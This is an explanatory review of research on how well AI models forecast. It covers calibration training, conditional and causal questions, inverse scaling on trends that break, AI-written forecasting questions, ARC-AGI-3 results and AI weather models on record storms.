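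People can also improve a model's forecasts without making it much more capable in general. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small language model on about 52,000 forecasting questions, which other models had written from news articles. They tested it on events from May to August 2025, after its training data ended. It matched much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration. Giving it relevant news articles also helped a great deal, even though the articles were published at least a month before the outcome.

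A less capable system can therefore forecast about as well as a much more capable one. This doesn't show that a very capable model could be a terrible forecaster. The special training also had benefits beyond forecasting, since the model became better calibrated on tests that had nothing to do with it.

Answering the questions in this study is closer to noticing a new problem than answering yes-or-no questions is, because the model has to think of the answer itself. One question is who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The model gives a name and a probability q that the name is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the name is right and −q² if it is wrong, so a wrong answer loses nothing if q is 0 and one point if q is 1.

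Training on this score alone made the model explore less on hard questions, probably because an answer with almost no confidence is safe. Rewarding only correct answers made its calibration worse, so Chandak and colleagues combined the two rewards. A similar tension could arise for foresight in general, since a system that learns to avoid being wrong might also learn not to mention unlikely dangers.

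### Conditional and causal questions

Someone preparing for a problem needs to know both how likely it is and what would happen under each possible response. Alexander, who interviewed researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that they tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier. The models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and didn't seem to fully understand what a condition was. The researchers expect this ability to improve gradually. They think AI is still worse at it than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how it compares with an average smart person. They are working on a better test.

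Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether more people will die in a flood if the authorities order an evacuation than if they don't. The correct answer may be yes, because authorities order evacuations in the worst floods. Someone who took this as advice would leave people in their homes. The authorities need to know how many people an evacuation would save in the same flood, which is a causal question.

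One way to turn conditional forecasts into a causal one is to hold everything else constant. The forecaster adds the predicted water level, the time of day and other relevant facts to the condition, then compares cases that differ only in whether there is an evacuation. With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 combinations. No human team would make a separate forecast for each, but an AI could with some extra computing. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company already tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also depends on listing the facts that matter, which people find difficult when a problem is new.

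Causal forecasts are hard to check in the real world because nobody can, for example, rerun a flood without the evacuation. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can play on from the same saved game repeatedly to see the range of outcomes, and change only one thing to see what it causes. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but if models are much worse at causal questions than at ordinary ones in Freeciv, the same may be true elsewhere.

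ForecastBench also provides little evidence about how well models forecast severity, because its yes-or-no questions don't test whether a model gives sensible odds to extreme values such as a record river level. The institute plans to add questions about ranges of values in autumn 2026.

### Questions about the next decades

Nearly all the evidence about AI comes from questions whose answers were known within a few months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an advantage when forecasting years ahead. Good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this properly. The 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders in Tetlock's research show that some long-range prediction is possible, but people made all of them.

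Alexander describes a way to test forecasts without waiting for the events, which is to ask an AI that knows nothing about modern events to predict them. For example, researchers could train a model only on text from before 1930, ask it about the following fifty years, and check its answers the same day. A present-day model can't take this test, because it has read about what happened, and telling it to ignore that knowledge doesn't remove it.

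The experiment would be informative, but far less text survives from before 1930 than from the internet age, so the model would probably be much less capable than the best current ones. If it did badly, the cause could be its limited ability rather than how far ahead it had to forecast. Training several such models of different sizes would help show whether the more capable ones made better forecasts fifty years ahead. The training text would also have to be free of later additions, since even a modern foreword to an old book could reveal who won a war.

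### Forecasts about AI itself

Good forecasters have done particularly badly at predicting progress in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament about long-term risks to humanity with 169 superforecasters and specialists. The institute found that, on the 38 short-term questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, the two groups had been about equally accurate overall and much more accurate than educated members of the public, but both had underestimated AI progress.

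The clearest case is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold medal standard there in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, and the specialists 8.6%. The specialists' knowledge helped a little, but both groups thought the result was unlikely.

Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would, before the end of the year, solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He counts this as another miss. A system that forecasts elections as well as the best people may therefore share their blind spots on other subjects.

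Some of the experts he spoke to doubt that anything is wrong with the forecasts. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance to each of many events should expect some of them to happen. Misses about AI are also not independent, because progress in one ability usually goes with progress in others. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 10% chance, and all ten happen. If the milestones were unrelated, the odds against this would be ten billion to one, and the forecaster would clearly be incompetent. If all ten depended on a single question, such as whether larger models would keep improving, the chance would be 10%, and the forecaster would have been wrong only about that question. If this explanation is right, future forecasts about AI should be too high about as often as too low.

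Others think the usual forecasting method fails for predicting AI progress. Good forecasters normally start with how often something has happened in the past, then adjust a little for what is different this time. This works well when the world changes slowly. For AI, it may have been better to trust one big idea, that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data. Philip Tetlock called forecasters who rely on one big idea "hedgehogs" and found that they usually forecast poorly.

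The timing of the errors favours the second explanation. One correlated miss could account for all the bad forecasts from 2022. But forecasters in 2026 knew about the earlier surprises and could have corrected for them, so new errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to the same bad luck. This evidence is not conclusive, because people who collect failed forecasts about AI may overlook the successful ones. Both groups in the 2022 tournament also erred in the other direction, expecting climate technology to improve more than it did. That could be an ordinary mistake, or another case in which the past was a poor guide.

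If the method is at fault, nobody has found an easy way to correct it. Alexander asked the institute's researchers whether someone could ask an AI forecaster for forecasts that assume AI will advance very fast. They said this doesn't work because the model raises its probabilities on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would mean for each one.

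## Forecasts that get worse with capability when a trend breaks

AI models in forecasting contests mostly answer yes-or-no questions about the next few months, and more capable models tend to do better on those questions. In a May 2026 preprint, Merrill and colleagues gave models a task closer to what a planner faces. They asked models to predict the future size of a fast-growing quantity, such as weekly measles cases, whose growth might stop at any time. The more capable models did worse on the longer-range forecasts.

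Researchers call this pattern inverse scaling, where language models get worse at a task as their size, training data and computing power increase. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, found examples through a public contest in 2022, which drew more than 80 entries according to the organisers' announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize*. *Inverse Scaling* gives one cause as models' tendency to repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions in the prompt. A single model can also get worse at some tasks as it trains. Michaelov and Bergen, in *Emergent Inabilities?*, found eight such tasks for the model Pythia 12B, even though its general performance stayed high.

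In many early examples, performance fell as models grew but recovered in still larger ones. Most of these tasks were also narrow or deliberately tricky. Forecasting an epidemic is neither, so if the new result holds up, it is a more serious exception to the idea that capability brings foresight.

### Scoring the high end of a forecast

Merrill and colleagues asked models for five numbers per forecast, called quantiles. The 90th percentile, for example, is the number that a model assigns a 90% chance of the outcome staying below. It is effectively an estimate of how bad things could plausibly get, and most of the problems were with this estimate.

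Quantile loss, also known as pinball loss, grades each of the five numbers separately. If q is the forecast, y is what happens and τ is the level (0.9 for the 90th percentile), the loss is

- τ · (y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast, and
- (1 − τ) · (q − y) if it is below.

The penalty for a 90th-percentile forecast is 0.9 for each case below the actual count and 0.1 for each case above it. Suppose forecaster A puts the 90th percentile for an outbreak at 2,000 cases and forecaster B puts it at 20,000.

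| | Loss if 500 cases occur | Loss if 15,000 cases occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (2,000) | 150 | 11,700 |
| B (20,000) | 1,950 | 500 |

B's loss is 1,800 higher than A's in a small outbreak and 11,200 lower in a large one. If these are the only two possibilities and p is the chance of a large outbreak, B does better on average when 11,200p exceeds 1,800(1 − p), or when p is above about 14%. Below that, B does worse on average, even though the score penalizes underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates.

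The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the average quantile loss over all quantile levels. Unlike the Brier score, it has no maximum, so one absurdly high forecast can make a model's average score much worse.

### Strategy games

The study covers 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. The first test used games of Freeciv between computer-controlled civilisations. The researchers stopped each game at turn 60 and gave the models a long written report on it. They then asked for forecasts of six quantities, such as how much money a civilisation would have, at seven points from 30 to 210 turns later.

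Misreading the reports can't explain the errors. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a companion paper about the game worlds, found that nine of the models made almost no mistakes when asked about facts already in the reports.

Merrill and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which ranges from −1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) to +1 (the rankings are identical). The correlation was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. If capability and accuracy follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.42 means the more capable of two models forecasts less accurately about 64% of the time.

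The 90th percentiles account for most of this reversal. More capable models detected a civilisation's fast growth and raised their 90th percentiles to match, but they didn't lower their 10th percentiles to allow for a collapse. Collapses were common, with the treasury falling by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of cases. Lee and colleagues report that, by the last two dates, about half of the treasury outcomes were below the models' 10th percentiles, when only a tenth should have been.

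The games alone are not very strong evidence. More capable models did worse on all four quantities that often fall, and better on the two that rarely or never do (technologies and overall score). But the correlation with capability was −0.46 for the treasury and close to zero for population (−0.12) and the number of cities (−0.10). The questions also came from just 11 games, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall result, −0.72 to −0.02, accounts for uncertainty from the sample of models but not from the sample of games.

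### Synthetic epidemics

The researchers ran a cleaner test on a simulated epidemic. They used the standard SIR model, which divides a population of N people into S susceptible, I infected and R recovered. Each day β · S · I / N people catch the disease and γ · I recover. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially if β is greater than γ. On a random day between 70 and 149, a public health measure cuts β by 30% to 70%, and cases peak and decline.

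The models received the first 60 days as a list of numbers, with no hint that the numbers represented infections, and forecast up to 210 days beyond that. Exponential growth can't last that long. An epidemic that doubled every week would grow about a billionfold in 210 days, and the largest simulated population was one million.

The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. In a control experiment, the numbers rose in a straight line before dropping, and the correlation was +0.61. So a crash alone doesn't put capable models at a disadvantage. If a straight line breaks, a forecaster who extended it is wrong by a modest amount, but extending exponential growth past its end produces errors that keep multiplying. (An appendix calls the control's correlation null, which contradicts the +0.61, but the contrast with the epidemics would survive either way.)

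The researchers didn't test exponential growth that continues, and they argue that doing so would add nothing. I think this is a gap, because bold forecasts ought to do well on such series, and a forecaster can't tell in advance which kind of series it has.

Models from different companies differ in too many ways to show what makes the forecasts worse, so Merrill and colleagues tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. They tested each size before and after post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each version forecast the same 100 synthetic epidemics. The table shows the errors 210 days ahead, measured by CRPS.

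| | Median error | Average error, extremes removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70 billion, after | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405 billion, before | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405 billion, after | 23,000 | 36 quadrillion |

Greater size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and together they made them far worse than either did alone. On straight-line series, however, all four versions had average errors between about 6 and 7. This comparison is the study's best evidence about causes because it changes one thing at a time, but it is also the least like real forecasting. The models continued a string of numbers without being asked to think about what the numbers might be.

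### Diseases, house prices and hyperinflation

The researchers then used historical data, again without telling the models what the numbers represented. The data included daily COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, house prices in 19 American cities up to December 2005 (shortly before the crash), and consumer prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation. It also included 1,339 measles seasons, each from one state, from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine.

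| Series | How far ahead | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 | 30–210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | 12–48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
| Measles | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

The measles results show the same pattern over time as the games. More capable models were better at predicting measles over the next two weeks but worse at predicting it four months ahead.

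Influenza did not show the effect. The correlation was +0.14 on 50 recent American flu seasons and +0.22 on severe historical epidemics, though only seven models were tested on the epidemics. Neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Merrill and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, because it shows that disease data alone don't cause the problem. They say flu didn't overshoot enough, since even the most explosive historical epidemics had a median overshoot of only about three times.

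That may be right, but flu cases also rise faster than a straight line and then fall, the shape that is supposed to cause the problem. The researchers didn't say beforehand how much overshoot would cause it, so the flu result narrows the claim more than it confirms it.

The measles result also depends heavily on three models from the company Mistral, which are among the least capable in the study but forecast measles very well. Without them, the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20 (on a slightly different set of models from the table's), and a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance. Two of the three are the same model under different names. But when the researchers kept only one model from each release, the correlation stayed negative in all 10,000 random selections, so duplicates don't explain the pattern.

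### Why a yes-or-no score gives the opposite ranking

On yes-or-no questions about the same games, the more capable of these models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of +0.45. To check whether the type of question explained the difference, Merrill and colleagues took the five-number forecasts for the four quantities that often fall and calculated the probability each one implied that the outcome would be above a threshold. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.50 when they scored these forecasts by Brier, but −0.51 when they scored the same forecasts by CRPS.

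A forecaster can have a better Brier score than another but a worse quantile loss. Suppose forecaster A gives a 20% chance that an outbreak will exceed 1,000 cases, and forecaster B gives 40%. Outbreaks reach 1,500 cases 40% of the time and 500 the rest of the time. B's probability is exactly right, and B has the better Brier score, 0.24 against A's 0.28. But B's 90th percentile is 20,000 cases, far above the size of any outbreak, so B's average quantile loss at that percentile is 1,910, against 110 for A. B's Brier score would stay the same even if B raised the 90th percentile to 20 million, as long as B still gave a 40% chance of more than 1,000 cases.

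CRPS captures this because it is the sum of the Brier scores for the yes-or-no question at every possible threshold. B gives at least a 10% chance of exceeding every number from 2,000 to 20,000. If only 500 cases occur, each of those 18,000 thresholds adds at least 0.01 to B's score, or at least 180 in total.

The researchers scored the measles forecasts at nine thresholds, from one that 90% of outcomes exceeded to one that 10% exceeded. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. Their worse CRPS results must therefore come mostly from even higher thresholds, which few real seasons reached.

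Another result in the appendices supports this. Outcomes should exceed a model's 90th percentile estimate 10% of the time. For measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead, they exceeded it 79% of the time on average, so most of these estimates were much too low, though the more capable models came closer to 10%. A small number of very large overestimates drove up the average errors. The Mistral models' average errors were about 400 cases, while those of three other models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, were more than 100,000.

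This makes the measles result less alarming than the study's title, and it fits poorly with Merrill and colleagues' explanation that capable models do badly because ordinary outcomes fall well short of the models' high estimates. In the measles data, outcomes were usually higher than those estimates. A health official might reasonably prefer a forecaster who is usually closer but occasionally wildly wrong, provided that someone checks for implausible numbers before ordering hospital beds.

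Even so, ForecastBench and similar contests would miss such errors, because they ask only yes-or-no questions.

### Knowing about the crisis and following the trend

The models may have forecast poorly because the prompts didn't identify what they were forecasting. Merrill and colleagues tested this by naming the subject. When they gave the country and starting date for COVID-19, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39, so the more capable models became the better forecasters. For house prices, it rose to just above zero. Naming the subject helped somewhat with measles and the synthetic epidemics, but made no difference with hyperinflation.

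A vaguer hint, that the current trend might or might not continue, helped much less. It had little effect on forecasts of COVID-19 or hyperinflation, though it improved those of house prices. A general reminder to be uncertain apparently doesn't indicate which way to be uncertain, or by how much.

Ignorance of the crises doesn't seem to explain the failure on hyperinflation. When the researchers asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable model in the study, got all 12 right. Both misses concerned Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, where the models described the boom before the collapse.

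This test was easier than it sounds, because knowing that Brazil had hyperinflation is different from knowing when it ended. One of the forecasts is stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices from data for 1985 to 1989, wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, then added "But following the trend..." and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high. It had identified the possible reversal but failed at the next step of foresight, which is to give that possibility a sensible weight.

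One example can't show how often this happens, but some evidence from inside other models suggests that a forecast can leave out information the model has. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, on a model built for forecasting and on two general models. In all three, the probes' probabilities were much better calibrated than the ones the model gave in its answers. When a change to the prompt shifted a forecast, the probes predicted the direction of the shift in 84% of cases, even when the influence wasn't visible in the model's written reasoning. Training a probe may also correct a model's habitual errors, so the gain in calibration may not come entirely from information the model already has.

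Naming the subject improved the COVID-19 forecasts, but this result is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The models' training data included a great deal about the pandemic, so a country and a date may have been enough for them to recall roughly what happened next. If so, naming the subject helped them recall the outcome rather than predict it, and would not help in this way with a problem nobody has met before.

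### How much the result can support

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the trend had broken. They acknowledge that they therefore can't say how often models would fail in practice. The choice matters because how often growth continues determines whether bold forecasts are good or bad. In the example with forecasters A and B, the answer changed at 14%. A researcher who collected only booms that lasted longer than anyone expected could probably have shown that the cautious models were the bad forecasters.

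The measles data are better because the researchers used every season with adequate records, however mild or severe. But every measles epidemic ends, usually within months. So the data can show how models handle a trend that is certain to break soon, but not whether they can tell which trends will break.

The results may also depend on how little the models reasoned. In every test except the games, the researchers set reasoning to the lowest level available. They later reran three of the most capable models on measles with reasoning switched on. At the longest ranges, the errors hardly changed. Errors at 16 weeks were 520 to 628 cases, and reasoning reduced GPT-5.1's by 22 and the other two models' by less or not at all. Reasoning helped more at 8 and 12 weeks. The rerun doesn't settle the question, because it used series whose subject the models already knew, where the inverse pattern was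 already weak. In the games, 11 models reasoned normally, and the correlation for them was −0.56. That is stronger than for the whole group, but it could be chance with so few models.

It is also unclear whether people would do better. In a pilot, Lee and colleagues gave ten people 24 of the game questions. Their combined forecasts were about as good as dividing the probability equally among five ranges of values, so the pilot can't serve as a standard for human performance.

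No model in the study scored above 155 on the Epoch index, and the best models now score well above that. Earlier cases of inverse scaling disappeared in larger models, and this one could too, though Merrill and colleagues note that it hadn't in the most capable models they tested.

### Newer models in the same game

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the study or repeated it with newer models. The closest work is *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which also used Freeciv and asked for the same five quantiles, 60 to 300 turns ahead. It tested eleven models with reasoning switched on, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

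This time the more capable models did better. The correlation between a general capability index and forecasting skill was +0.84 in standard games, +0.67 when the models could see only what one civilisation saw, and +0.92 in games with different rules and maps.

Newer models may no longer have this problem, but Li and colleagues also scored the forecasts differently. They put treasury and population on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast ten times too high gets the same penalty at any size. This greatly reduces the penalty for wild overestimates. If forecaster B had said 20 million instead of 20,000, B would do worse than A on the ordinary scale whether 500 or 15,000 cases occurred. On a logarithmic scale, B would do better on average if large outbreaks came more than about 46% of the time. Li and colleagues also limit how far the score for any one game and type of quantity can fall.

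The treasury showed the clearest inverse scaling in the earlier games, but it is one of the quantities that were moved to the logarithmic scale, so the new result doesn't refute the earlier one. Scoring the new forecasts on both scales would show whether the difference came from the models or the scoring.

Their work also gives a rare estimate of how much forecasts could still improve, at least in this small world. They replayed games from the same saved position with different random events, and estimated that a forecaster who knew everything about the current state could remove about 68% of the error of a simple trend line. The best model, GLM-5.3, removed 37%. Some of the gap is due to information the models didn't have.

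Other abilities that foresight requires were less closely tied to capability. Li and colleagues asked the models to work out from past behaviour which civilisations were more aggressive or keener to expand. The correlation between capability and success was between −0.03 and +0.11. GLM-5.3, the best at forecasting quantities in standard games, did slightly worse than chance. But the task is very hard. Even a statistical model with privileged data on each civilisation's behaviour ranked only 59% of pairs correctly, so more capable models had little room to do better.

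The models also had to predict the effects of an intervention, such as adding money to a treasury or destroying cities. They often got the direction right but predicted much too large an effect, and some predicted equally large effects from trivial changes. More capable models tended to make smaller errors, but in standard games all eleven would have done better by predicting no effect. Only Claude Opus 5 beat that baseline in any of the three settings, and it did so in one, by one percentage point.

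## Noticing and handling situations without precedent

Forecasting contests and the experiments on broken trends don't test noticing, because somebody else writes the questions. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, a LessWrong essay, similarly argues that practice improves the forecasts people have decided to make but barely affects how they choose what to forecast. Some evidence about noticing comes from AI systems that write their own questions. Tests in situations outside a system's experience show how well it handles them.

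### AI systems that write their own questions

Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced models can now come up with their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. Hürriyet Daily News, which reports the claim, gives no figures for how good the questions are.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system from FutureSearch, another forecasting company, generates questions. The system starts from a "seed", such as a news article or a company's revenue forecast. One AI agent searches the web and proposes up to seven questions about what might happen next. Another makes each question precise, and several more discard questions that are trivial, ambiguous or hard to check. In autumn 2025, the system turned 2,500 seeds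 into 14,073 questions and kept 1,499.

Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of these questions had a clear answer when the time came, compared with about 92% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. The estimate comes from a sample of 100, so the true share without a clear answer could be from about 1% to 8%. Outside forecasters rejected 37 of another 149 questions, mostly for being trivial or uninteresting.

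The system generated questions on topics taken from what people had written. It asked, for example, whether the United States would record at least 2,000 measles cases in 2025 and whether a NATO country would shoot down a Russian drone. These questions are useful, but people had already noticed measles and drones. Without such writing as seeds, according to Bosse and colleagues, language models tend to repeat themselves or propose topics that are too broad. This is discouraging, and it is one of the few direct observations about noticing new problems, though they give no figures for it and the models date from 2025.

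The filters would probably also have removed any question about a novel problem, because they kept only questions that would have a definite answer by the end of 2025. A danger that nobody has identified usually looks vague at first and may take years to appear.

More capable models were better at forecasting the answers. Working from the same research, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and GPT-5 Mini 0.155 (lower is better). But Bosse and colleagues didn't compare how well different models wrote the questions, so their results don't show whether more capable models are better at noticing new problems. The training questions that Chandak and colleagues used are even weaker evidence on this, because each came from an article that already contained the answer.

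In late 2025, Ryan Adler, a superforecaster who writes forecasting questions for a living, tried to get leading models to do the same work. His verdict is the title of his article for Good Judgment, *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* (2025). He admits that he cares whether AI makes his skills obsolete. Newer models may also do better.

A clearly worded question may still not be useful. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues measured the usefulness of questions with a method that could also be applied to questions from an AI. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about AI risk, then estimated how informative each answer would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

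Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives some disaster a 10% chance and expects a related question to have a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would raise the forecast to 30%, and a no would lower it to 5%. If these probabilities are right, knowing the answer reduces the forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.08. A question that would leave the forecast at 10% either way would not improve it, however precise the question is. Somebody must still identify the possible disaster before this method can be used.

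Checking a model's list of dangers against later events would test noticing more directly, but such lists are hard to score. A list of 10,000 dangers will include almost anything that happens. The entry "flooding" would have been correct for the Ahr valley but too vague to help the people who lived there. A fair test would limit the list's length, set in advance how specific each entry must be, and compare the list with one that people wrote at the same time.

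Researchers can also use a model to search for dangers that nobody has seen. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. It used a weather model that can calculate which changes to the starting conditions would produce a chosen outcome. Small changes were enough to give Fiona a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and hit the American East Coast in 2012. The invented storm was also stronger than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. An emergency planner could test a plan against such a storm. But Hakim and Agrawal chose the outcome, so their method found a new route to a danger they already had in mind.

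### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine the same rules into harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper about an AI system for exploring unknown environments, 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are for official tests and 55 for a competition, and these are not generally available.

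The score for each level compares the number of actions that the AI needed, a, with the median for people who completed the level, h:

min(1.15, (h/a)²).

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains that later levels count for more because a player might pass the early ones by luck. In a game with five levels, the levels are worth 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total score. An AI that completes all five with twice as many actions as people scores 25%. One that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20%. A low score can therefore mean either that an AI finished the game slowly or that it didn't finish.

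People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but when the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two models scored 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's tests that spring. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

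With the standard harness, Astra carries only its own notes from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize tested both with different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
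| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra, using the adapter and with reasoning set to none, beat its best standard score by 34 points. Keeping a fuller record of the game evidently helped more than thinking longer about each move. OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol retained its reasoning and had its conversations condensed, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first.

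Which score to use depends on the purpose. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. On that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's adapter score of 99.9%, which exaggerates how much the model itself improved.

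The improvement is very large either way. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It took notes in a compact code of its own, recording where things were and what they did. In a separate test where it could run programs, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This is roughly what one would expect from the theorem that general agents contain world models.

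ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests planning and acting. It also tests a limited kind of noticing, because the player has to discover what the problem is. But the player knows there is a problem, and can experiment until it makes sense. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. The only penalty for a mistake on the way to completing a level is the extra actions it takes. Developers can also study the public games, so the type of game is no longer new to them, even if the test games are.

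### Storms stronger than any in the data

Weather forecasters have to extrapolate from the storms they know, because they can't experiment on a hurricane before it arrives. The hardest case is a "gray swan", an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from an AI model's training data.

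The weather model FourCastNet normally learns from global data for 1979 to 2015. Sun and colleagues removed every sample with a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above, a quarter of the data. They then tested the model on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class. They also trained a control version on an equally small dataset that kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting points to make sure a bad result wasn't due to chance.

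In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the control version's forecasts had Lee reaching Category 5. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, then recovering slowly to no more than a moderate Category 3. Results for the other storms were similar. If a storm was already stronger than anything in the training data when the forecast began, the model predicted that it would weaken.

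These errors are the most dangerous kind, because people who saw a forecast of a moderate storm would have no reason to doubt it. They wouldn't have found one in the model's general record either, since it was about as good as the control version at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker storms, and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. So a weather model's average accuracy, the counterpart of a capability score, can hide a complete failure on the events that matter most.

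FourCastNet couldn't forecast tropical storms stronger than any in its training data, but it could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another. When Sun and colleagues removed the strong storms from only the western Pacific, the model still forecast several there with pressures well below the Category 5 threshold. For 3 of 13 storms, it matched the version trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help in the same way. They were always in the training data and had equally low pressures, but different physical processes drive them.

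In April 2024 a storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, nearly twice the area's maximum in the data used to train the AI weather models GraphCast and AIFS. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that both models still forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. They attribute this to "translocation", or learning from equally strong storms of the same kind in other regions. To test this, they trained GraphCast further on data altered so that similar storms elsewhere never brought more than 30 millimetres, and its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30.

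This is good evidence that GraphCast relied on storms elsewhere, but weaker evidence that it can't extrapolate. The altered data still included the winds and moisture of very wet storms, paired with too little rain. Even a model that extrapolates well would have learned the same false rule. The cyclone experiment is a better test of extrapolation because it removed the strong storms instead of understating their rainfall.

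Some of AI's apparent weakness on extremes comes from the way researchers test it. Many AI weather models give a single forecast close to the average of what might happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that tomorrow will reach 43°C and an 80% chance that it will reach 38°C. The average is 39°C. If researchers check only the days that reached 43°C, a perfect forecast of the average looks four degrees too low every time.

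In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this argument and test four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes. The AI systems forecast heat and cold beyond local records better than a leading physics-based system did, at almost every lead time from 2 to 10 days. Their advantage on wind shrank for records broken by wide margins. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) also found a clear advantage for AI on record heat in every region they examined.

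The choice of score can even change which model ranks highest. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compares AI models with a physics-based model that predicts record-breaking weather much more often. The physics-based model usually does better if researchers look only at records that occurred, and the AI models do better if false alarms count heavily. An official who can evacuate a town cheaply might reasonably prefer the physics-based model, while one whose warnings people have started to ignore might prefer the AI models.

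The cyclone experiment's result still stands. Both versions of FourCastNet gave single forecasts and had the same tendency to smooth out extremes, so the difference between them must come from the missing storms. The recent successes also concern local records, and a temperature unprecedented in one valley may be common in the training data for another. Training the newer systems without the strongest events would show whether they can extrapolate.

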